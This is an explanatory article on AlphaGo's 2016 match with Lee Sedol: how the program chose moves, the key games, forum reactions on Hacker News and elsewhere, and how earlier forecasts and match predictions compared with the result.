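# How Hacker News reacted to AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, March 2016

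## The match, the program and the forum

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional, at a hotel in Seoul, and won four of them. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. Lee was 33 and had won 18 world titles. Google billed him as the best player of the past decade, and he was fourth in an unofficial world ranking that week. The games were streamed live on YouTube, and people discussed them heavily online, including on Hacker News (HN), a forum for people interested in computing and start-ups.

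### Why Go was harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an opponent's stones removes them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A classic chess program uses tree search. It tries each legal move, each reply to it and each reply to that, down to some depth, and then scores the positions it reaches. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives estimates of about 35 possible moves in an average chess position and about 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

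Scoring the positions was harder still. In chess, a count of the pieces plus a few rules of thumb gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, a count of the stones is a poor guide, according to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), and nobody had found rules that worked well. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues called the difficulty of scoring positions the most frequently cited reason why the game was hard. They added that many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn to score positions.

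The best programs of the time avoided the problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, such a program plays the game to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and counts how often each side wins. These programs played at a strong amateur level, but Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten 9-dan professionals (the top rank) only with a head start of four or five stones.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

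The network in that 2014 paper, a joint effort of the University of Toronto and Google, was the forerunner of AlphaGo. Maddison and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server and trained a 12-layer neural network to predict the next human move. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, and the expert's move was among its ten most likely 94% of the time. The second figure is more useful for search, because a program can concentrate on those ten or so moves and mostly ignore the other 240. Playing on its own, without looking ahead, the network beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97% of games, but won only 11% against the Monte Carlo program Pachi when Pachi ran 100,000 simulated games per move.

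AlphaGo has a network of the same kind, the policy network, which proposes likely moves in a position. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, reported that DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from human games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. (They put the previous record at 44%, apparently counting the 2014 network as part of their own project.)

Imitation alone would at best have taught the network to play like the people in the database. So DeepMind had it play thousands of games against versions of itself and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes choices that led to wins more likely and those that led to losses less likely. After this stage, the policy network could beat leading Go programs without any search.

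DeepMind also used self-play to train a second network, the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from the program's own games. Researchers had thought such a scoring function was out of reach.

In a real game, tree search combines the two networks:

1. From the position on the board, the policy network suggests a few promising moves, then promising replies to those, and so on down the line.
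2. The value network estimates the winner in the positions that the search reaches, which saves following every line to the end of the game. The program also plays simulated games to a finish, as older Monte Carlo programs did.
3. The program repeats this many times and plays the move that has done best across the simulations.

The policy network keeps the search tree narrow, and the value network keeps it shallow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Silver and Hassabis said Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo.

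AlphaGo's play puzzled spectators in Seoul because the program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. When it is ahead, it will give up points to remove a small risk, which looks like a blunder to anyone counting points. Irpan (2016), who blogged during the match and professed to know nothing about Go, noticed after game two that the commentators found such moves strange, and attributed the moves to this rule. The professional An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move might be a declaration of victory. Viewers often could not tell from the board alone whether an odd move meant that AlphaGo had gone wrong or that it was comfortably winning.

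### From London to Seoul

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against the strongest other Go programs, and it won 499 of 500 games running on a single machine. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, the reigning European champion and a 2-dan professional, to its London office, where he played AlphaGo in private from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when it announced the win alongside a paper in *Nature* describing the method, and said that AlphaGo would play Lee next.

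The Fan Hui games were the only public evidence of how well AlphaGo played against professionals, and they were a poor guide to what Lee would face. Fan was not among the world's top 300 players, and many people, including Lee, expected Lee to win. But DeepMind had spent the months since October improving the networks and the search. It later reported that the version that went to Seoul won more than half its games against the October version, even after giving it a head start of three or four stones. Those games were between versions of AlphaGo, which can exaggerate progress. Chris Maddison, by then on the AlphaGo team, told Nina Haikara of the University of Toronto that internal tests had given the team some confidence, but that "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did".

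Each player had two hours per game, then three overtime periods of 60 seconds. White received 7.5 points for moving second, and the winner of the match would receive $1 million. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur who had co-written the 2014 paper, sat across from Lee and placed the stones for the program.

The table follows the log in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) and the game reviews that An Younggil and David Ormerod wrote for the website Go Game Guru. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) confirms the final score.

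| Game | Date in Seoul | Winner | Moves | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo (White) | 186 | A close fight; Ormerod picked out Lee's move 129 as the losing one |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo (Black) | 211 | Move 37 surprised everyone, but Lee's errors in overtime probably cost more |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo (White) | 176 | AlphaGo had control by move 48 and then held off Lee's attacks |
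| 4 | 13 March | Lee (White) | 180 | Lee's move 78, then AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 |
| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo (White) | 280 | AlphaGo slipped around move 48, drew level by move 90 and edged ahead |

All five games ended in resignation. AlphaGo had won the match after the third, but the rules called for all five to be played. After his win, Lee asked to take Black in the last game. According to the commentary in Google DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, he had already won as White and wanted the harder test of playing Black, since AlphaGo did better as White.

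Human experts judged where the turning points were, and they were not always sure. In game two, professionals thought the lead changed hands several times. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said AlphaGo's own estimate had favoured it from about the halfway point.

### Moves 37 and 78

Go players value the corners and edges of the board highly because enclosing territory there takes fewer stones. In game two, Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge to claim that side. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally touching Lee's. The move seemed to let Lee wall off the whole edge. In exchange, AlphaGo gained influence over the centre and the top of the board, which is much harder to measure.

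*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, describes watching live and at first taking the move for a beginner's. Michael Redmond, the 9-dan professional commentating in English, thought somebody had passed on the wrong coordinates. Lee left his chair with his clock running and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. The move did not win the game by itself, and expert reviewers judged that Lee was ahead for several stretches after it.

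Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure seems to come from the program itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that an AlphaGo team member said on the game three broadcast that the move had started with a human probability of 0.0001. This is best read as a network's estimate of what people do, based on the games in its training data. AlphaGo therefore did not find the move by copying people, since the search and the value network had to outweigh a very low starting estimate.

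By the middle of game four, the commentators had begun to expect Lee to lose because AlphaGo had so much influence in the centre. With move 78, Lee placed a white stone directly between two black ones, almost at the middle of the board, a play known as a wedge. It complicated a position that had looked settled, and the Chinese champion Gu Li called it a "divine move". Google estimated the chance of somebody playing it at 1 in 10,000.

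AlphaGo answered badly, and its estimate of its chance of winning was slow to fall. NPR (2016) quoted Hassabis's explanation on Twitter that the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". The program then played a run of very poor moves and later resigned, as it was set to do once its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%. Ormerod suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which saves time by neglecting lines that look unpromising, although one of those lines occasionally decides the game. He was writing before DeepMind had published any analysis, but such a search could easily pass over a move rated at 1 in 10,000.

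### Hacker News and its archive

The start-up investor Y Combinator has run Hacker News (HN) since 2007. The site's readers are largely programmers and others who work in or around technology companies, so most who commented on the match were more likely to know about software than about Go. Any registered user can submit a link, which others can vote up and comment on. Replies to comments form a branching thread. According to the site's FAQ, HN ranks a story by dividing its points by a power of its age, and ranks the comments in a thread the same way. User flags, moderators and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect the order. Some voters liked a comment that appears near the top of a thread, but its position is weak evidence of what HN readers as a whole believed.

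Old threads remain searchable through HN Algolia, a free public service. Algolia's developer documentation, *HN Search API*, describes filters for stories or comments, author, thread, and time range, with timestamps in seconds. To cover 9 to 15 March 2016 (UTC), a reader would search comments from 1457481600 up to 1458086400 for a word such as "AlphaGo". A word search misses comments like "he should have resigned" that don't name a player, so a careful reader would also open whole threads.

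Each game began at 1 pm in Seoul, which was 4 am universal time on the same date but still the previous evening in the United States. On the US east coast, the first four games started at 11 pm on 8, 9, 11 and 12 March. American clocks then went forward an hour, so game five started at midnight between Monday 14 and Tuesday 15 March. An American who wrote about "tonight's game" on 9 March meant game two, which is dated 10 March in the record.

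## What commenters wrote about the games

Hacker News had threads on several of the games, but the description of the forum below is based on fewer than ten comments, all from around game one. They come from copies in an index of HN comments on YouTube videos, a personal blog and a news article.

Only traces of the later threads are available. Hacker Newsletter's *Issue #291* (2016), a weekly digest of links from the forum, lists a discussion of game two, and *Issue #292* (2016) lists one of game three. A post on Michael Tsai's blog, *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016), credits HN for Cade Metz's *Wired* article about move 37 and links to HN again beside a report on game five. None of the three reproduces any comments, so it is unclear how HN readers reacted to move 37 or Lee's win in game four. For those games, the comments below come from Slashdot, an older technology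 forum, and from boards for Go and chess players. They are included for comparison and are not evidence of opinion on HN.

### Game one

Shortly before the first game, the HN user pschanely posted a link to the stream and asked whether this was "the most important human-computer matchup of our lifetimes". pschanely thought it should be a bigger deal. The copy of the Hacker News comments shows no answer. A similar argument broke out on Slashdot after game two. One commenter said most AI researchers would have expected the quiz show Jeopardy, which IBM's program Watson had already won, to be harder for a computer than Go. Another replied that Watson won because of its speed on the buzzer, and wanted future contests to remove such advantages. For Go, that commenter proposed dropping the time limits and having five to ten top players choose each move together.

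The HN user dzdt complained that neither commentator on the official stream knew anything about AI, and wished they would stick to strategy, which they did know. The complaint was partly fair, because a viewer who doesn't know that AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory will misjudge many of its moves. But the commentators learned this during the week. In Metz's report on game four, quoted on Tsai's blog, the co-commentator Chris Garlock explained AlphaGo's slack moves as a sign that the program had calculated that it was ahead.

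Someone replying to dzdt was more interested in how the commentators talked about the program. This person wrote that they clearly treated it as Lee's equal and began calling it "he" instead of "it" halfway through. (The author is uncertain because the copy runs two user names together here.) The same person had read that Deep Blue played chess very mechanically, whereas AlphaGo seemed to play much like a human.

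People found machine play uncanny well before it involved neural networks. *Chasm of comprehension*, a blog post on baffling computer moves, quotes Garry Kasparov on a pawn sacrifice in his first match against Deep Blue: "I could smell--a new kind of intelligence across the table". After losing the 1997 rematch, he spoke of being afraid when faced with something far beyond his understanding.

A longer HN comment, by the user fhe, described AlphaGo's play as unlike a human's. Splinter's *Here's what's exciting about Google's AI beating a human Go champion* reprinted much of it, with the caveat that fhe was an amateur player who had studied AI in college. Fhe had learned Go as a teenager in China, where students learn to treat connected stones as a single unit, like one in an army, that can be strong, weak, alive or dead. Fhe called this "chunking", and thought nobody could play coherently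 while considering a hundred stones one by one. Fhe thought some of AlphaGo's moves made no sense in those terms, and suggested that the program might not chunk at all, or might chunk in its own way, without the analogies people draw from the physical world.

The two impressions can be reconciled. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself, so it would probably play many familiar moves and some very strange ones. Fhe's guess about what happens inside the program is harder to support, because a strange move can also come from maximising the chance of winning or from reading further ahead than the spectators. Splinter also raised the second possibility, and nobody could rule it out by watching the board.

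### Following the calculation by hand

The HN user clickok, who knew about neural networks and reinforcement learning but did not play Go, found game one an odd experience. Something complicated was happening, and knowing the methods did not help clickok appreciate it. Clickok could understand Deep Blue's combination of tree search and position scoring, and could imagine doing a primitive version by hand, but thought a few passes through AlphaGo's value network with pen and paper would probably take longer than the time allowed for the match.

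A second version of the argument, in the blog post *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol*, puts more weight on insight. clickok says a person can spend a weekend writing a chess program that crushes humans, and that writing it and playing against it may give them some feeling for how it "thinks". clickok then asks whether anyone could get the same insight into AlphaGo's decisions.

The layer sizes below are those commonly given for the version in *Nature*. They have not been checked against the paper, so the arithmetic based on them is only an estimate.

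1. The network receives the board as 361 points, with 49 numbers describing each point.
2. The first layer applies 192 filters, small grids of learned weights, to the five-by-five patch around every point. That takes 361 × 25 × 49 × 192 multiplications, or about 85 million.
3. Each of the next eleven layers applies 192 filters to three-by-three patches of the previous layer's 192 outputs. That is 361 × 9 × 192 × 192, or about 120 million per layer and 1.32 billion for all eleven.
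4. The last few layers, which boil everything down to a single estimate of who will win, add less than 0.2 million.

The total is about 1.4 billion multiplications. At one a second, without sleep, a person would need about 44 years to evaluate one position. Many of the numbers are zero, but even skipping nine in ten multiplications would leave more than four years of work. Lee and AlphaGo had four hours of main time between them in each game. By these figures, clickok was right by a wide margin. DeepMind had also improved the networks again before the match in Seoul.

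Deep Blue's actual computation was also far beyond what a person could do by hand, though. It examined 200 million positions a second, and a person scoring one position a second would need more than six years to score that many. A person can score one chess position by hand, or search a handful of them, and clickok claimed no more than that.

The two machines differ more in how their evaluations were made than in the length of the calculation. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the Deep Blue team, said in a 2005 interview quoted by Splinter that the team had found it needed to "put the chess knowledge in". People chose what Deep Blue should look for, so a chess player who checks one of its scores can see which considerations produced it. Training, rather than people, set the individual weights in AlphaGo's value network. A person who spent 44 years on the multiplications would end up with an estimate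 of the chance of winning and over a billion intermediate results, few of which would correspond to anything a Go player has a word for.

AlphaGo was only partly opaque. Its developers could read its move probabilities and its estimated chances of winning. These figures show that it misjudged game four and roughly when its estimate changed, but not the reasons for the estimate.

### Game two on other forums

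Go players call a play like move 37 a shoulder hit. In emeraldemon's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, the user Shenoute had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it at the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. Shenoute asked whether that move was the shoulder hit. Another user, mumps, replied that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider.

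RobertJasiek found the move less foreign, noting that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, had played comparable moves when building a large area in the centre. RobertJasiek thought Takemiya would have approved. This human precedent counts somewhat against fhe's idea that human concepts could not explain AlphaGo's strange moves. On a computer-chess forum, in the thread *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, the user Leto passed on the commentator Michael Redmond's view that the program must have come up with the move itself rather than taken it from a database.

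Slashdot readers argued over whether to call AlphaGo's play creative. In the comments on *Human Go Champion 'Speechless' After 2nd Loss To Machine*, one person described AlphaGo as very intelligent but "not creative or insightful", and expected Lee to become competitive over 10 or 20 games by learning to manipulate it. In response, another quoted An Younggil, who had called move 13 creative; Redmond, who had found great beauty in the opening; and Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go software SmartGo and had called move 37 creative. This commenter conceded that one could define creativity so that no computer qualifies, but said Go players do not use the word that way.

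A sceptic answered that people also call coffee mugs with faces on them creative. To this person, creativity meant noticing that an unfamiliar position vaguely resembles a familiar one and adapting a known trick to fit. Others thought that was a fair description of what a trained network does. Move 37 meets the Go players' standard, since it was a very unlikely move judging by human games, and strong players came to admire it. The sceptic wanted to know how the program found the move, which raised the problem clickok had described after game one.

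Commenters also had trouble working out why Lee lost. Shenoute reported that a professional named Kim, commentating on the American Go Association's stream, saw no mistakes by Lee around move 150, apart perhaps from one fight that Lee had not started. Lee said afterwards, in the report that Slashdot linked to, "From the beginning there was no moment I thought I was leading". The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, and that the game appeared to confirm AlphaGo's ability to judge positions.

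Some users watched Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones. Uberdude admired Huang's poker face. But seigenblues wrote that a few professionals had privately called Huang a possible distraction, because Huang's emotions did not match the position. In game one, for instance, Huang had smacked down a corner stone with obvious excitement, although seigenblues did not think much of the move. (Another user, mitsun, thought it was good.)

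Commenters in emeraldemon's thread discussed whether DeepMind could change AlphaGo between games. One user had heard that the program was learning all the time. Uberdude corrected this, saying that a developer had stated on the game two broadcast that the same version would play the entire match. Any weakness Lee found in one game would therefore still be there in the next.

### Game four and the question of a flaw

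After Lee's win on 13 March, users in the Life in 19x19 thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) argued over whether move 78, the wedge, was "god-like or brilliant bluff". One user reasoned that if the wedge failed against the correct reply, AlphaGo had a real flaw, because this kind of wedge is an ordinary tactic that it should have found.

Commenters discussed AlphaGo's answer at K10 to Lee's wedge at L11. The user Solomon, a strong amateur, maintained that L10 was the better answer and would have left Lee worse off. Solomon first thought of the wedge as a kind of trick, then withdrew this as disrespectful because it was still Lee's best move. Kirby agreed on both points and took some comfort in people being able to identify a mistake by such a program. According to hyperpape, however, An Younggil said that he had not seen L10 while watching.

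Uberdude suggested that AlphaGo missed the wedge because its search had hardly looked at the move before Lee played it. For an expected move, the program could reuse analysis from earlier turns, but here it had to start almost from nothing. Uberdude also had the impression that AlphaGo answered faster than usual, but yoyoma replied with a chart showing that it used its normal minute or so. It took longer only at move 87, when its estimate finally fell. yoyoma thought more time at move 79 would probably not have helped, because the trouble lay too many moves ahead.

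That interpretation fits the published facts best. It requires only that AlphaGo gave the wedge a low starting probability and that its value network misjudged the positions that followed. RobertJasiek argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that AlphaGo "does not read", meaning that it samples lines of play and leaves gaps where a careful player would check every plausible reply. Uberdude objected that by this definition humans do not read either. They were partly disagreeing about the word "read", but the reviewer David Ormerod also suspected gaps in the search.

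Lee later settled part of the argument about bluffing. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he chose a move he would not have made against a human, to induce a calculation error. He felt he had cheated, played game five without trying to induce an error, and lost. Game five therefore did not test whether the weakness could be exploited again, even though the program had not changed.

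The user belikewater thought AlphaGo would probably make the same mistake if Lee repeated his moves. This is plausible but not certain, because the simulated games in its search involve chance. AlphaGo would also have had to reach the same position, 77 moves into the game.

Slashdot readers mostly discussed whether AlphaGo's weakness could be fixed. In the comments on *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Beats Google's DeepMind AI For First Time* (2016), javilon predicted that DeepMind would analyse move 79 and might fix a whole class of mistakes. Another commenter warned that correcting move 79 could just as well lead to a meltdown at move 81, and a third doubted that the program could train itself out of the weakness without its designers' help. The optimists pointed to chess, where computers had only got stronger, and one wrote that "any blind spot would get fixed over time".

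The sharpest version of the exploit idea had come three days earlier, after game two, when a Slashdot commenter wrote that Lee was playing like a Go champion and needed to play like a programmer. The commenter suggested mirrored moves or wildly bad ones, in case AlphaGo had learned to handle only good play. The most prominent reply, which readers rated higher than the comment, was that bad moves just make a computer's job easier and that nothing would break AlphaGo.

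### Later attacks on Go programs

Research on later programs supports the commenter more than the reply. (This account is from general knowledge of work up to 2024, unchecked against the papers, and newer results may have changed this conclusion.) In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 90% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the adversary.

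Its best-known method is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

In game four, Lee found a single difficult move in a position that might never come up again, whereas the ring is a method that works from the start of a new game. Outsiders could not try it on AlphaGo because DeepMind did not release the program. Lee's win was the only one by a human in AlphaGo's 74 official games, and by itself it is weak evidence that people could have beaten AlphaGo regularly. But blind spots have been harder to fix than expected. When researchers retrained KataGo to resist the known attacks, newly trained adversaries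 still found ways to beat it.

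## How far off the forecasts for Go had been

During and after the match, people often said that the experts had been wrong about Go. Among the surviving HN comments, only one, by clickok, addresses this. In the version that *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol* reproduces, clickok found it "kinda shocking" that AlphaGo could go from mid-level professional to world class in months, and reasoned that progress is fast once somebody finds an approach that works. clickok also pointed out that a 2009 thesis had mentioned early Go work by David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, so by that count the win had taken seven years.

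clickok was surprised but did not admit to an earlier forecast of their own. HN readers did look back at someone else's. On 20 March, five days after the match, the user nl posted IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), in which Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team predicted when a computer would master the game. The post received 58 points and 20 comments, but the surviving record does not include the comments.

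Hsu was guessing a date years ahead. After DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, people were guessing who would win in Seoul. Some guesses of each kind turned out right, but the long-range guesses went wrong for different reasons than the match predictions did.

### Ten years away

The most pessimistic forecast for computers came from the New York Times in 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Notch one more for computers* quotes the newspaper as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", but it took less than 19 years.

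Hsu wrote in 2007 that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". He was right about the date, but he wanted to repeat Deep Blue's approach, with hardware that could search more than 100 trillion positions a second. His gut feeling was that a trillion would be enough. AlphaGo won with far less search and with the help of Monte Carlo methods, which Hsu had doubted would matter much in beating the best humans.

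The best-known forecast is by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone. In 2014, *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a head start. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post from that May, quotes his answer, "I think maybe ten years", and his remark that he did not like to make predictions. The *Wired* writer thought even ten years might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months after that post and Lee 22 months after it. In January 2016, wasoxygen, writing on the forum Hubski, paired the old forecast with Coulom's reaction to the Fan result: "This is a really big result, it's huge."

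Ten years was a reasonable forecast based on the trend. Programs still needed a head start against professionals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also writing in 2014, estimated that they were gaining about one amateur rank a year. But the trend didn't account for a new method. In the comments under *The Mystery of Go*, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. Somebody replied that people had surely tried lots of buzzwords. Lamb explained that this was a specific algorithm, but did not expect it to match the best programs either.

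Google wrote after game five that AlphaGo had reached the milestone "a decade earlier than many predicted", without naming anyone. Others described the same consensus:

- Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist quoted in McGill University's *Experts*, said many people had thought human-level play was another decade away.
- Lynn, a scholar of Korea at the University of British Columbia, wrote during the match that most experts had thought so.
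- Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* attributes a similar remark to Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind.

All of them described other people's expectations, and did so after AlphaGo had beaten Fan. Their statements are good evidence that "ten years" was a common answer, but not good evidence that many people had worked it out independently. Coulom's guess pointed to 2024, about eight years later than AlphaGo managed it.

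Some forecasters had already brought their dates forward. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. Their estimate was 30% before the Fan Hui match and 90% after, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). "Before" must mean before the match was announced, since AlphaGo had beaten Fan in private two months before the question opened. A 30% chance every year would make a win more likely than not within two years. But beating any ranked professional would have counted, and most were much easier to beat than Lee.

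### Predictions for the match

*Nature* collected predictions to go with the paper, and Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reprinted them. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said, "I would put my money on the human". He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and noted that Deep Blue's line of programs had needed eight years to get from beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, but it took just over six weeks.

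Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who knew how strong Lee Sedol was and had heard more about the program, gave each side a 50% chance. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said he had expected Fan to win, but he did not predict the result of the next match. Silver said DeepMind would be "very disappointed if we lose", but acknowledged that humans had tricks the team could not train against.

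The evidence for what the top players predicted is second-hand. According to Wikipedia, Lee initially expected to win in a "landslide". This is consistent with what he told reporters after game one, "I never thought I would lose", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. Lynn reports that Ke Jie, the world number one, had predicted 5–0 or 4–1 for Lee. Lynn also cites a Sina report of 10 March that Ke, after two games, gave himself a 60–70% chance against AlphaGo.

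Amateurs mostly agreed with the professionals. In a poll on Life in 19x19, 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, including 29 who predicted a 5–0 win. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, congratulated the seven people who had picked 4–1 to AlphaGo. The poll now shows twelve votes for that score, so at least five people voted after they knew the result. The programmer Jeff Atwood admitted in *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, on his blog Coding Horror, that he had expected AlphaGo to win one or two games.

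The exceptions included the Life in 19x19 user pookpooi, who had predicted 5–0 to AlphaGo, and a member of the computer-chess forum, who had written before game one that an AlphaGo win would not be surprising. Google later overstated the surprise when it said the result came "To everyone's surprise, including ours".

### What game one should have changed

After the first game, one user in the computer-chess thread *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* declared the contest over, now that a computer had beaten a 9-dan professional. Another replied, "The match is not yet a foregone conclusion." Even after game two, the blog post *the man machine battle moves beyond the board* (2016) said it was too early to draw conclusions from two games.

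How much a single game should change someone's mind depends on what they thought possible beforehand. Suppose that someone gave AlphaGo a 10% chance in each game, whatever happened in the others. The chance of it winning at least three of five is then:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or under 1%.

At 80% per game, the same calculation gives 94%. Suppose a person is sure that one of the two per-game figures is right but doesn't know which. A win for AlphaGo is eight times as likely if the true figure is 80%, so each win multiplies the odds on that figure by eight. The table shows how confident in the 80% figure this person should be, starting from even odds or from strong doubt.

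| AlphaGo's wins in a row | Began at 50% | Began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 89% | 30% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96% |

For someone who began undecided, AlphaGo's win in game one was strong evidence that it was not a weak opponent. Their estimate of its chance of winning the match should have risen from 48% to 87%. A strong doubter could reasonably still have favoured Lee after game one, but not after game two.

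The warning was right about the final score, though. A single win is weak evidence of whether AlphaGo's chance in each game was 60% or 80%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then give the higher figure only a 57% chance of being right. With three games left, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at 25%, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance in each game. At 80% per game, Lee's chance of winning at least one would have been 49%. He won game four. A 25% chance comes up fairly often, so this does not prove that the 73 forecasters had overreacted, but two games were little evidence for a figure as high as 91%.

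### Had skilled forecasters got it right?

Years later, people disagreed about what odds the best forecasters had given AlphaGo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recalled that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) had given it about a 20% chance against Lee. A critic objected that on 8 March forecasts for AlphaGo had averaged 65% on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and 64% on Metaculus, and that both figures had changed little since early February. Yudkowsky replied that those averages included everyone who took part, while he had meant only superforecasters.

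Comments on Good Judgment Open partly support him. One superforecaster went from 10% to 5%, and ranked the question among the five they felt surest of, out of about 50. Another was at 8% and knew that most people disagreed, but said they had chosen that number partly to play the site's scoring game, so it may not have been exactly what they believed. Two people are too few to show what superforecasters as a group thought. The crowd thought the actual result was more likely than not, and gave it 13 times the probability that the 5% forecaster did.

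The forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning the match also put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65–75%. If AlphaGo had the same chance in every game, a 70% chance of a 5–0 loss would leave it only about a 0.3% chance of winning the match. The 5% makes sense only if the forecaster was unsure how strong AlphaGo was, and thought it was probably weak but might have become much better. The forecaster conceded that its level in March was unknown.

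### The October games

Most of the match predictions failed on that unknown because they rested on the October games, in which AlphaGo had shown real weaknesses. The forecaster who gave the 5% figure relied on commentary by the professional Myungwan Kim, who thought that AlphaGo mistimed moves and would stop improving if it mostly played itself. Fan had also won two of five informal fast games played alongside the formal match. The forecaster noted that chess programs had taken nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, and called five months "really ambitious".

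A commenter offered a good counterargument. DeepMind knew how strong its program was and could have waited, so it probably would not have chosen a date in March, with a $1 million prize at stake, if it had only a 5% chance of winning. The forecaster did not want to read too much into the company's behaviour. But it was one of the few public clues to what had happened since October, and it correctly suggested that the program's chances were better than 5%.

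Some Go players saw the problem too. On 30 January, Uberdude (2016) suggested that the version Lee would face might be stronger because DeepMind could train it on professional games instead of amateur ones. Uberdude still expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but was very uncertain how much the program had improved. After game one, the professional Cho Hanseung said it had improved greatly since October.

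### How big was the improvement?

The blogger who copied clickok's comment put the jump at 500 to 600 Elo points but showed no working. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a gap of 500 to 600 points means winning about 95 to 97 games in 100.

Solving the formula for the rating gap gives 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee therefore implies a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 240 points. This agrees with Hsu's rule of thumb in IEEE Spectrum that a gap of 200 to 300 points means winning four games in five. But with only five games, a standard 95% interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game runs from 28% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a rating between about 160 points below Lee's and 920 above it. One more loss would have cut the estimate to 70 points, and a 5–0 result would have given no upper limit.

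In October, AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, counting the fast ones, which again implies a lead of 240 points. If its lead over Fan in October was the same as its lead over Lee in March, it had improved by the whole difference between the two men. The 5% forecaster thought Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, which implies a difference of more than 380 points. Even by that sceptic's own estimate, AlphaGo had improved a great deal, although with so few games the true gain could easily be hundreds of points larger or smaller.

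DeepMind's later ratings fit the blogger's estimate better. The commonly quoted figures are 3,144 for the October version and 3,739 for the one that played Lee, a gain of 595 points. These figures are from general knowledge and have not been checked against DeepMind's 2017 paper. The ratings are based largely on games between programs, so a gain of 500 to 600 points is plausible but not established.

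## What the match was taken to say about general AI

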